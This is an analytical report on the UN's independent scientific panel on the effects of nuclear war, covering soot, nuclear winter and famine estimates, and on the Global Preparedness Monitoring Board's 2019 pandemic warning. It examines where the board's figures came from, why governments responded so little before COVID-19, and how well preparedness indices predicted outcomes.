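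Some nuclear strategists also object on grounds of deterrence. Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute that US Strategic Command sponsors, argued to a National Academies committee in 2023 that deterrence would weaken if Russia and China came to think that fear of environmental damage would stop the United States from using its weapons. Similar worries may have influenced some of the abstentions. *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a report by Pugwash, an international association of scientists who work on arms control, describes Nordic governments as reportedly concerned that opponents could use such resolutions to challenge NATO's deterrence. Denmark, Finland and Sweden had abstained. Speakers at the same workshop presented models in which staple crops in the Nordic region fail almost completely for up to five years after a major nuclear war.

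The sponsors argued that better evidence would help disarmament talks and strengthen the taboo against nuclear weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). Mian argued, more practically, that countries that have never studied nuclear war would also suffer from one and need an impartial account of what would happen to them.

Britain was right that nobody needs a panel to learn that nuclear war would be terrible, but estimates of deaths from the resulting famine range from a small number to billions. A government cannot plan food reserves without some idea of which is closer to the truth. Riley's claim that the panel could find nothing new is also hard to reconcile with its power to commission modelling. The suspicion that the study serves a campaign is better founded. Reaching Critical Will lobbied for the resolution and called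 the study a useful tool for building support for abolishing nuclear weapons, and Robock told the Bulletin that the study would speed up adoption of the prohibition treaty.

### The panel at work

The United Nations panel's 21 members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. Some come from opposite sides of the main scientific dispute, which is over nuclear winter. Georgiy Stenchikov co-wrote one of the first Soviet studies of nuclear winter, in 1983. Manvendra Dubey works at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory where several scientists doubt the results of such studies. The panel also includes Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

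The panel first met in New York in September 2025 and chose the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as its chair. The next month, she told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the members had formed three working groups. The first studies physical effects, including blast, fire, radiation and climate; the second studies direct impacts on people, ecosystems and agriculture; and the third studies how damage would spread through economies, infrastructure and governments. The groups planned to meet every two or three weeks (Cetto, 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). The work spans seven research areas, which is probably why The Japan Times reported seven working groups.

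The Assembly told the panel to consult widely, and Cetto planned its first consultations with scientists for December 2025. One invited contribution, Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, reviews the research on food with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. On 30 April 2026, Ireland and New Zealand hosted a consultation in New York during the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), civil society groups asked for regular contact between the panel and outside experts, and some participants wanted the panel's findings to feed into disarmament negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the meeting that the panel's aim was not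 to be alarmist. The panel had 20 members by then (Nakamitsu, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

The UN scheduled further panel sessions in Geneva for 14–18 September 2026, according to UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026). The panel does not appear to have published interim findings. Its chair must brief the Assembly in 2025 and 2026, but Cetto's first briefing covered only how the panel was organising its work.

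At least one member had a conclusion in mind at the start. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at the first meeting that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". His experience of the medical effects is a good reason to have him on the panel. But about two billion people survive even in the highest famine estimate described below, and governments that opposed the panel will look for signs that its members decided the answer in advance.

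### Soot, cooling and famine

Nuclear explosions over cities would start many fires at once, and the fires would produce soot. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so it tends to rise further. If it stays in the lower atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot that gets there could spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

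The amount that gets there depends on four quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

Estimates of the soot from a nuclear war are the product of four quantities, none of them well known, so their errors multiply. Robock and colleagues use 150 million tonnes of soot for a war between the United States and Russia. If each quantity were half the value assumed, the total would fall to about 9 million tonnes, which is still nearly twice the 5 million tonnes they use for a war between India and Pakistan.

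The researchers then put the soot into climate models, and the resulting weather into models of crops, livestock and fisheries. A team led by Jonas Jägermeyr found that 5 million tonnes of soot would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year, more than any natural variation on record. In a 2022 paper, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that the same amount would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. Larger regional wars could threaten one to two billion people with famine.

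With 150 million tonnes, about six billion people would die of famine in Robock and colleagues' estimate. This figure depends on several assumptions about how people respond:

- International food trade stops completely.
- People waste no food, and eat what is in storage within the first few months.
- They eat half of the livestock in the first year, and then eat the crops that would have fed the other half.
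- Each country gives enough food to as many people as it can feed, and everyone else starves.

The estimated death toll could be too high, because some trade would probably survive and farmers could switch to hardier crops. But after a nuclear war, few governments could ration food as efficiently as the model assumes. The model also leaves out losses of fertiliser, transport and labour, as well as fallout and damage to the ozone layer, so Robock and colleagues think it probably underestimates the harm.

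Whether a regional nuclear war would be a global catastrophe depends heavily on the soot it produces. The estimate of 255 million deaths is well below the 10% threshold, but the estimates for somewhat larger wars are well above it.

The main dispute is whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a city fire after an attack in an India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and others replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel. In the 1980s, Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory argued that too much was uncertain to know how a nuclear war would alter the climate.

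Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists have mostly divided by employer, with universities and civilian agencies on one side and weapons laboratories on the other. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgement, and criticises them for not working with civilian researchers. Some civilian researchers also have political aims, as Robock's hopes for the prohibition treaty show. Whatever either side's motives, researchers could measure how much fuel a modern city contains.

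A National Academies committee reviewed the dispute in June 2025 and mostly avoided ranking the studies. According to Ross, the committee found broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but disagreement about whether the soot would get there. It called for better data on urban fuel and better models of fire. Scientists can test their smoke models against large wildfires, some of which create storm clouds that lift smoke very high, but they can't run a test on a whole burning city.

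The Academies also advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Salem (2025), *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is sensible if researchers have modelled little besides the 150-million-tonne case. But it would be bad advice for a panel on global catastrophic risk if it led assessors to drop the worst case, which is the main reason to have such a panel. The UN panel could avoid the problem by publishing results for a range of soot amounts and stating its confidence in each.

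### Consequences without probability

The Assembly asked the panel only about consequences, so the panel will not estimate how likely a nuclear war is. UN officials have commented on the risk, however. In April 2026, Nakamitsu said that nuclear risk was at its highest level ever and cited the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock, which the magazine's experts had set at 85 seconds to midnight. The clock is a symbolic measure of danger and does not give a probability.

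Leaving probability out has advantages. Nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states has never happened, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on, and any estimate would require judging the intentions of governments. Members from Los Alamos and China's weapons academy could probably never agree on one, but they might agree on what a given amount of soot would do to a harvest.

The cost is that nobody can compare the result with other hazards. Suppose that a war between the United States and Russia would kill 300 million people if little soot rose, and six billion if a lot did. The expected number of deaths per year then depends as much on the chance of war as on the soot:

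| Chance of war per year (illustrative) | Little soot, 300 million deaths | Much soot, 6 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 6 million |
| 1 in 100 | 3 million | 60 million |

The panel will also have trouble keeping probability out altogether. Its working groups have discussed which war scenarios to use, and readers will assume the chosen scenarios are plausible. If the report describes only an all-out war, critics can call it alarmist, and if it describes only a regional war, governments may take that as the worst case. The panel can still give the likelihood of an outcome once a war has started, such as the chance that a particular attack would put more than 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. A cross-hazard panel could combine that figure with someone else's estimate of the chance of war.

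### Temporary panel, renewed WHO mandate

A temporary panel is easier to create than a permanent one. Ireland and New Zealand needed only a majority in the Assembly, and they asked governments for a single report rather than a new institution. The fixed deadline also requires the members to finish about three years after the resolution, whereas UNSCEAR took six years to complete its latest cancer review. A short project can also attract senior scientists who would not commit to a decade of meetings.

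The panel's small budget and lack of permanent staff limit what it can do. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes the budget as extremely tight. Ireland and New Zealand have contributed money. The panel may commission modelling, but that work needs funding, and Robock and colleagues report that no key US federal agency funds research on the effects of nuclear war.

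The other loss is that nobody will have the job of correcting the report after 2027, even if researchers measure urban fuel properly in 2030 and the soot estimates fall by half. UNSCEAR could lower its Fukushima dose estimates seven years after its first full assessment because it still existed. The UN did not update its 1988 study for more than 35 years, although climate models and nuclear arsenals changed greatly in that time.

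WHO may provide some continuity. In 2025 the World Health Assembly renewed the organisation's mandate to study the health effects of nuclear weapons and nuclear war, for the first time in three decades. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, led the effort with Samoa and Vanuatu (McGinty 2026, *Let us be guided by past harms to prevent future ones*). Williams expects WHO to complement the UN panel, review existing research without new modelling, and report by 2029. The panel will have finished by then, so it will be unable to use WHO's findings or answer questions about its own findings.

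Governments could also keep the work going themselves. NPT News Review's *The Security of All Peoples* (2026) proposed that each member of the NPT name a national contact for research on nuclear war and ask its science academy to draw up a research plan. UNSCEAR already relies on national contacts to collect exposure data. The Assembly could reconvene the panel every few years by majority vote, which no nuclear-armed state could veto. But those states could still withhold money, and their weapons laboratories could withhold data the panel needs.

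## What did the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warn of in 2019?

*A World at Risk* (2019), the first annual report of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The GPMB could draw on a century of influenza pandemics, whereas the UN's nuclear war panel has to study a kind of war that has never happened. Because the board monitored governments' readiness, most of the report is about plans, money and who would be in charge.

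### How the board came about

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and governments and the WHO reacted late. The UN Secretary-General appointed a panel and then a task force to work out what should change. The panel proposed a council of member states to deal with health crises, but the General Assembly had not decided on the proposal when the Graduate Institute (2016) wrote about it. The WHO and the World Bank instead set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of individuals with no formal power over governments. They launched it on 24 May 2018, during the World Health Assembly, to monitor governments, companies and civil society groups, according to IISD (2018). The board first met that September (World Bank's *Global Preparedness Monitoring Board convenes for the first time in Geneva* (2018)).

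The board's co-chairs were Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of the WHO, and Elhadj As Sy, who led the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. Other members included Anthony Fauci, who ran the US institute for infectious disease research; George Gao, head of China's disease control centre; and the health ministers of Russia and Rwanda. Seven of the 15 members worked for national governments, whose preparedness the board was supposed to judge.

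The board described itself as independent of everyone, including the WHO and the World Bank, which had set it up, and its members served as individuals. But it had many ties to the bodies it monitored. The WHO hosted its secretariat, whose staff wrote the report, and the WHO and the World Bank each prepared one of the seven background papers. Germany, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and Resolve to Save Lives, a health initiative, paid for the secretariat, and senior executives of Gates and Wellcome sat on the board. Even the best-known phrase in the foreword, about a "cycle of panic and neglect", came from the World Bank, whose president had said nearly the same sentence at the launch, as UN News' *New health board aims to break ‘cycle of panic and neglect’* shows.

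Despite these ties, the board wrote that the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund intended to pay out early in an outbreak, was not working, partly because the conditions for its insurance payments were too strict. It was gentler with the WHO. It found the organisation's coordination stretched, but its main complaint was that the WHO had too little money, and the WHO probably agreed.

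### Where the 50 to 80 million came from

According to the board, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population. The board estimated that a similar disease would kill 50 to 80 million people in a population four times larger. Scaling the 1918 toll in proportion to population would give as many as 200 million deaths.

The lower figure comes from a study in *The Lancet* that the board cites. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) collected death records from the countries that kept good ones in 1918–20. The excess death rate varied more than thirtyfold between countries, and income explained much of the difference. The researchers fitted a model that predicts excess deaths from income per head and distance from the equator, and applied it to the world of 2004. It predicted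 62 million deaths (range 51 to 81 million), 96% of them in developing countries. The board seems to have rounded that range, as Scientific American had in *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*.

By 2019 the world's population had grown from 6.4 billion to about 7.7 billion, which would raise the central estimate to about 75 million, although rising incomes would lower it. Murray and colleagues considered their result a plausible upper bound, but the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson was less sure. The model implied that death rates in rich countries would be a third of those in 1918, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". He added that nobody knew how the 35 million people then living with HIV would fare (CIDRAP News' *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, from a University of Minnesota news service).

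The board also had a much higher estimate, from the background paper on respiratory pathogens by Nuzzo, Mullen and colleagues (2019) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They started from 50 to 100 million deaths in 1918 and used what they called simple arithmetic to estimate 100 to 400 million today, though their low end must allow for some improvement in medicine. The board cited their paper next to the *Lancet* study but left this range out.

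The board's scenario was severe but not the worst case. Eighty million deaths would be about 1% of the 2019 world population, and even 400 million would be about 5%, half of the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The board also noted that an engineered pathogen could be as bad as a natural one or worse, but it did not estimate how many people one could kill. Its only estimate of deaths was a range based on the 1918 pandemic.

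### Where the 5% came from

The board took its cost estimate of $3 trillion, or up to 4.8% of world GDP, from a 2014 CNBC news story. The figure goes back to the World Bank, which estimated in 2006 that a severe influenza pandemic would cost 3.1% of GDP, or about $2 trillion. Two years later an internal bank report raised this to 4.8%, or more than $3 trillion, and put the deaths at 71 million (CIDRAP News' *World Bank says flu pandemic could cost $3 trillion* (2008)). Press reports at the time did not explain the increase. The deaths and costs in the board's foreword therefore come from separate models, both based on the 1918 pandemic.

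The dollar figure was also out of date. By 2019 the world economy had grown to nearly $90 trillion, so a loss of 4.8% would have been more than $4 trillion.

*Pandemic Risk* (Jonas, 2013), a World Bank background paper, attributed about 60% of the cost of a pandemic to people trying to avoid infection and 28% to absence from work. COVID-19 later gave a rough check on the total. Before it spread, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the world economy to grow by about 3% in 2020, but it shrank by about 3%. That shortfall is larger than the estimated 4.8%, even though COVID-19 killed far fewer than the estimated 71 million people. The estimate was probably too low because the modellers did not expect governments to close so many workplaces for so long.

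### The 36-hour error

Many newspapers misreported the scenario. Vavra (2019), in *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people*, wrote that the deaths could happen in less than 36 hours. The South China Morning Post's *World unprepared for pandemic that could kill ‘80 million in 36 hours’* made the same claim, and both articles attributed the report to the WHO instead of the board.

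The 36 hours in the report is the longest a traveller would need to get between any two places. The board mentioned it to explain why a disease would spread faster than in 1918, when people crossed oceans by ship. It did not say how long the deaths would take, but the 1918 pandemic lasted about two years. No infectious disease could kill 80 million people in 36 hours, which would be more than two million deaths an hour.

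Ancer checked a *Daily Mail* headline for the fact-checking organisation Africa Check and quoted the original sentence in full. Ancer accepted the headline, which described an outbreak circling the world in 36 hours and killing 80 million people. The headline is closer to the report but still slightly off, because one infected passenger can cross the world in 36 hours, but an outbreak needs weeks to grow after the passenger arrives.

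### Seven actions by September 2020

The board found that most countries had not met their existing obligations. The International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, require governments to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. Only about a third of countries had the necessary capacities in 2018. Fifty-nine had written a national action plan to fill the gaps, but none of the plans was fully funded. Heavy spending on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had left the WHO's emergency fund with $8 million in July 2019. The board thought preparedness was cheap by comparison, at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

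It demanded seven actions and attached tests to each, all with the same deadline of September 2020. The table gives the main ones.

| Who should act | What the board wanted | Main tests for September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heads of government | Meet their treaty duties and fund preparedness every year | Countries that had assessed their capacities by July 2019 have a costed plan and have begun to carry it out |
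| 2. G7, G20, G77 and regional organisations | Keep their promises on money and policy | Each group monitors its own commitments |
| 3. All governments | Appoint a senior coordinator and hold regular exercises | The 59 countries with plans name a coordinator |
| 4. Countries, donors and international institutions | Prepare for a lethal respiratory pandemic | Donors set timelines for a universal influenza vaccine and broad-spectrum antivirals; the WHO and its members draft options for sharing samples and treatments for other pathogens |
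| 5. IMF, World Bank and other funders | Treat pandemics as an economic risk | The IMF and the World Bank include preparedness in their reviews of countries |
| 6. Donors and WHO members | Pay more for poor countries' plans and for the WHO | WHO members agree to higher contributions at the 2020 World Health Assembly; the emergency fund gets $100 million a year |
| 7. The United Nations | Decide who leads in a health emergency | The UN runs at least two system-wide exercises, one of them on the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen |

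Outsiders could check many of the tests, but most measured paperwork. A government could pass the third test by giving an official a new title, even if that person could not get the health, finance and transport ministries to work together. The UN exercises are the main exception, since an exercise can show that a plan fails.

### What the background paper added

Nuzzo and colleagues reviewed dozens of earlier reports on preparedness and interviewed experts from governments, companies and international organisations. They defined a high-impact respiratory pathogen as one that spreads easily through the air or in droplets and generally kills at least 1% of people known to have it. Their main finding was that high-level reviews had paid almost no attention to any such pathogen except influenza.

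The world had built its pandemic defences around influenza. The agreement under which countries share virus samples in return for vaccines covers only pandemic influenza. Manufacturers knew how to make influenza vaccines in bulk, but nobody had a licensed vaccine against any human coronavirus. The paper lists coronaviruses among seven groups of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic. Five of the seven, including coronaviruses, had no systematic surveillance.

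The paper also went further than the board in describing how a response would break down:

- Tracing the contacts of infected people would quickly become impossible, because each case of a disease like measles can have dozens or hundreds of contacts.
- Hospitals would run short of masks, gowns and isolation rooms, and many countries would be trying to buy the same supplies at once.
- The few countries with vaccine factories would serve their own citizens first. In 2009 Australia told a manufacturer to meet domestic needs before exporting influenza vaccine.
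- Many governments would restrict travel whatever the WHO advised, as more than a third had done during the West African Ebola epidemic.

The list resembles what happened in 2020, but the paper overestimated how long a vaccine would take. It estimated that developing one with existing methods took about 15 years and $1.4 billion, and described RNA vaccines as promising but not yet licensed. The first RNA vaccines against COVID-19 reached the public in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

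The board used some of this. In its fourth action it asked for sharing rules that go beyond influenza, and in its seventh it asked for an exercise on a deliberate attack, where police and health officials might want to handle the same evidence differently. But it wrote only a few sentences about the gap between influenza and everything else, and the only specific vaccine it proposed funding in the summary was for influenza.

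### No probability, date or culprits

The board called the pandemic a "very real threat" and wrote that its chances were growing, but it never estimated how likely it was. A number was available. Jonas had assumed a 1% chance of a severe influenza pandemic in any year, which gives an expected loss of:

1% per year × $3 trillion = $30 billion per year

The board may have used this number without stating it. It told governments that spending $1.9–3.4 billion a year on animal and human health systems would bring more than $30 billion a year in benefits. That estimate comes from a 2012 World Bank report and probably rests on the same assumption.

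At 1% a year, the chance of a severe pandemic during the board's initial five-year term was about 5%. Multiplying the 1% by Murray and colleagues' estimate of 62 million deaths gives an expected toll of 620,000 a year, which a government could have compared with other dangers. But the 1% is based on a single event in roughly a century, the 1918 pandemic. Jonas noted that two pandemics per century, each half as costly, would give the same expected loss. A prime minister who read "5%" might also have decided to leave the problem to a successor. I think the board would still have done better to publish the figure with its weaknesses, because "very real" could describe almost any probability.

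The report also gives no time frame for the hazard. September 2020 was a deadline for governments and institutions, and nothing in the text suggests that the board expected a pandemic before then.

The board was also reluctant to assign blame. It named countries that had done well, such as South Korea, which contained a second possible outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS in 2018, and Nigeria, which stopped Ebola quickly. It did not name any government as badly prepared, although it had data from 182 countries. It criticised only groups and institutions, such as the G7 countries, which had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build their capacities but had not monitored whether they kept the promise. Naming badly prepared governments would have been awkward for a board that included serving ministers and officials. It might also have made governments less willing to report their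 own weaknesses, since much of the data came from self-assessment.

### From a single warning to 90 indicators

The first report had no fixed set of measurements, so nobody could use it to tell whether the world was becoming safer from year to year. The board began developing one in 2020, aiming for "a single, authoritative roadmap for global preparedness", and published an overview in May 2023 (Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *GPMB Monitoring Framework for Preparedness* (2023)). Meanwhile, its reports covered COVID-19. The 2020 report estimated that preparedness would cost about $5 more per person per year, well above the first report's $1 to $2, and the 2021 report focused on unequal access to vaccines.

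In September 2022 Joy Phumaphi, a former health minister of Botswana, became co-chair of the board, with Jeremy Farrar of the Wellcome Trust as interim co-chair (Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (2022)). Farrar left the following year to become the WHO's chief scientist, another sign of the board's close ties to its host.

The Monitoring Framework's 90 indicators cover risk, preparedness and impact. WHO (2023) defines impact as how far preparedness makes emergencies less likely or less harmful. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board built the framework on the idea that global preparedness is more than the sum of national preparedness. A country can have excellent laboratories and still wait a year for vaccines if all the factories are abroad, and a score for each country would not show this.

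In 2024 the board listed 15 drivers of risk in five groups: social, technological, environmental, economic and political. They include mistrust between countries, inequality and intensive farming. The list is more useful than the 2019 report for deciding what to watch, because a government can follow trends in farming or trust every year. However, the board did not combine the drivers into a probability, so a reader could learn that the risk was rising but not how large it was.

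*A World on the Edge*, the board's 2026 report, turned to the impact of health emergencies. The board's staff compared six international emergencies of the past decade, using databases, national reports and published studies, and judged whether each trend was improving, worsening or unclear. The board concluded that outbreaks are becoming both more frequent and more damaging. Six events are few to base this conclusion on, particularly since COVID-19 did far more damage than the other five together.

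The evidence on access to vaccines is stronger. Mpox vaccines reached poor countries even more slowly than COVID-19 vaccines had, and this comparison probably understates how badly the mpox response went. Scientists spent most of the first year inventing the COVID-19 vaccines, but an effective mpox vaccine already existed when the emergency began in 2022, and rich countries were giving it to people at risk within months. Problems with money, regulation and supply therefore caused nearly all of the delay.

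The board also found that Ebola and COVID-19 had damaged trust in governments and respect for civil liberties, and that the damage outlasted the outbreaks. It saw some promise in AI for spotting new threats, but warned that without safeguards AI could reduce health security and widen gaps in access. Besides a permanent monitor, the board asked governments to conclude the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, a treaty intended partly to make access to vaccines fairer, and to secure money for preparedness and the first days of a response. At the time, development aid was falling to its lowest level since 2009.

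## Why did the 2019 pandemic warning change so little?

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its warning 19 weeks before the WHO declared an international emergency over a new coronavirus on 30 January 2020. By then, governments had done very little of what the board asked. They had certainly heard the warning, since Reuters and The Guardian covered the report and several board members worked for governments. But the report competed for attention with a round of UN summits that leaders attended in New York the week after its publication, where climate came first, to judge by the United Nations' *Tackling Global Challenges Together*.

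### What happened in 19 weeks

The tests for the board's seven actions were not due until September 2020, so nobody had failed one by January of that year. The record does show whether governments and institutions had started work on the actions.

The first action was for governments to pay for their national plans, but there is little sign that they did. According to The Independent Panel, in December 2019 the committee that oversees the WHO's emergency work called the effect of these plans unclear. The Panel knew of only nine countries that were carrying one out in 2024. On the second action, G20 health ministers met in Okayama in October 2019 and again supported preparedness, but they don't seem to have set up any check on their promises. The third action was for each country to appoint a senior coordinator. The White House had broken up its pandemic directorate in 2018 and did not restore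 it until 2021.

The fourth action, on lethal respiratory pathogens, had mixed results. The day after the board's launch, Donald Trump signed an order to improve influenza vaccines, though officials must have drafted it well before. That autumn the US government let funding lapse for PREDICT, a ten-year programme that searched animals for dangerous new viruses. The board had also asked for a system to share the genomes of new pathogens immediately. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the coronavirus by the first days of January 2020, but the authorities told them not to publish. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the genome without permission on 11 January.

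The clearest success came on the fifth action, which concerned lenders. In December 2019 donors agreed an $82 billion package for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, with a commitment to help at least 25 of them carry out pandemic plans. The previous package had contained a similar commitment, so this would probably have happened without the board. The sixth action included higher contributions to WHO, which its members did not agree to until 2022. In 2020 the United States, the largest contributor, announced that it was leaving WHO.

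On the seventh, the UN does not appear to have run either of the exercises the board wanted. The closest was a private exercise in October 2019, in which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation simulated a coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people. Two board members, George Gao and Chris Elias, took part. The board had also asked the WHO for a way to raise the alarm before a full emergency. The WHO still had none on 22 and 23 January 2020, when its emergency committee could not agree whether to declare an emergency and asked for an intermediate level of alert.

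### Too little time, and no duty to respond

Nineteen weeks was too little time for the report to change much. Many governments had largely settled their 2020 budgets by September, and no country could have built a laboratory network by January. The short time nearly explains why so little changed in those weeks, but it doesn't explain the lack of progress in earlier years. The International Health Regulations had required countries to have basic capacities in place by 2012. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reviewed the recommendations that panels had made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, and found many "poorly implemented, or not implemented at all".

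By February 2020 governments had an emergency declaration, a genome and accounts from Wuhan's hospitals, but most still waited for cases at home before acting. Lack of time doesn't explain that delay. In its 2021 report, the Independent Panel called February a lost month.

Another explanation is that nobody had to respond to the warning. The board had no mandate to report to the World Health Assembly, the World Bank's governing bodies or the UN, according to The Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026). So no government had to defend its record in a debate on the board's findings.

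A duty to respond would have had only a limited effect. The Regulations are binding, but countries that fall short of them face few or no consequences. In 2024, 99% of the 196 states party to the Regulations filed the self-assessment that the treaty requires. Voluntary checks were much less common, with 33 simulation exercises, 19 external evaluations and 13 reviews of real events. The WHO recommends that each country have an external evaluation every four to five years, which would mean 40 to 50 a year. Governments will fill in a form if they have to, but doing so costs them much less than maintaining a working laboratory.

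### A familiar warning without a number

The board's message was not new. A 2011 review of the influenza pandemic had already concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The Independent Panel counted 16 reports since 2009, from 11 panels and commissions, that made recommendations on preparedness. A minister could reasonably have seen the 2019 report as another in the series, especially since it gave no probability or date.

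Britain provides a rough test of whether a probability would have helped. The 2017 edition of the government's national risk register rated pandemic influenza among the more likely hazards and the most harmful, with up to 750,000 deaths. It listed new infectious diseases separately, with up to about 100 deaths. Officials had also rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 but did not act on many of the lessons. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

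The ratings influenced what Britain prepared for, but they didn't secure enough money even for influenza, and the low figure for other diseases was worse than having no figure. If the board had published the available estimate of a 1% annual chance of severe influenza, governments might have focused even more on influenza and less on everything else.

### Spending after the crisis

Voters give politicians little reason to spend before a disaster. In a 2009 paper, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with county election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

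GPMB (2020) put the economic case in one line: it would take 500 years to spend as much on preparedness as the world was then losing to COVID-19. At the board's estimate of $5 more per person per year, the world would spend about $39 billion a year, so 500 years of it comes to roughly $20 trillion. The board's statement also cites a World Bank projection that schoolchildren would lose $10 trillion in future earnings, which probably accounts for about half of that total. Dividing the yearly cost by the loss gives a break-even point:

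$39 billion ÷ $20 trillion ≈ 0.2% per year

Preparedness therefore pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, or reduces the damage by an equivalent amount. If the chance is about 1% a year, preparedness has to remove a fifth of the expected loss, or two-fifths if one leaves out the schoolchildren's earnings. That still looks like a good investment, but a finance minister pays this year and may have left office long before the benefit arrives.

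This explanation best fits what happened after COVID-19. Governments spent trillions of dollars during the emergency. In 2022 they set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare, but early pledges came to well under $2 billion. The WHO and the World Bank put the yearly shortfall at about $10 billion at the time, and the UN's latest estimate is $15 billion. If ignorance had been the main obstacle in 2019, the money should have kept coming after 2020, when everybody knew what a pandemic could do.

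### Did the scores measure the wrong things?

In October 2019, a month after the board's report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on 140 questions, mostly about whether a country had certain laws, plans and facilities. The average score was 40, and the index found that no country was fully prepared. But at a press briefing on 26 February 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the index that ranked the United States first.

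COVID-19 soon made the ranking look odd:

| Country | Rank of 195 | Score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 1,100 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | Under 1 |
| Somalia | 194 | 16.6 | 8 |

Early studies reached the same conclusion more formally. A 2020 paper by Abbey and colleagues, which the Independent Panel cites, compared OECD countries and found that the index overrated several high scorers and underrated some lower ones. Another 2020 study, by Najmul Haider and colleagues, tested both the index and the external evaluations that the WHO organises, and found that neither set of scores was associated with faster detection or fewer deaths.

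Such comparisons are misleading because countries with poor laboratories score badly on the index and also miss most of their deaths, so they look like successes. Somalia's government reported 127 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, but researchers who counted new graves in satellite images of Mogadishu estimated 3,200 to 11,800 extra deaths in that city alone by September. Age also distorts the comparisons, because the disease killed mainly old people and low-scoring countries tend to have young populations.

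Two later studies tried to correct for both problems and got different results. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries, adjusting for age and other factors, and found no meaningful link between either set of scores and infection or fatality rates. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted one another more. It estimated that, if this link is causal, there would have been 40% fewer infections had people everywhere trusted one another as much as Danes do.

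In 2023 a team led by Jorge Ledesma compared each country's estimated excess deaths with the number expected from its age structure. Countries with higher scores on the index did better, even after the team adjusted for income. This result held with one set of excess-death estimates but disappeared with those from the WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. The team included people who had worked on the index, among them Jennifer Nuzzo, lead author of the background paper that the board drew on in 2019.

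Preparedness probably did save lives, and the benefit showed mostly in the gap between countries with working health services and those without. The scores are little help in predicting how two rich countries will differ, because that depended on whether leaders used what they had. Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues, in an article summarised in Health Policy Watch's *Here is the 'Final Text' of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics*, argue that planners have also overlooked inequality, which makes it harder for people to follow health advice, for example if they get no sick pay.

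The faulty scores can explain some complacency in Washington and London, but not why countries that scored 30 didn't get the money to improve, since everyone agreed those countries were unprepared.

Some monitors now want to measure performance directly. One proposal is the 7-1-7 target, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day and respond effectively within another seven. The Independent Panel thinks this can show where a system is slow, but notes that there is still no good method for predicting how countries will perform in an emergency.

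### The board and the Independent Panel look back

In September 2020 the board called the response to COVID-19 a "collective failure" to take preparedness seriously and mostly blamed national leaders. Its full report, *A World in Disorder* (2020), describes the systems for detecting and responding to outbreaks as still "dangerously deficient and under-resourced".

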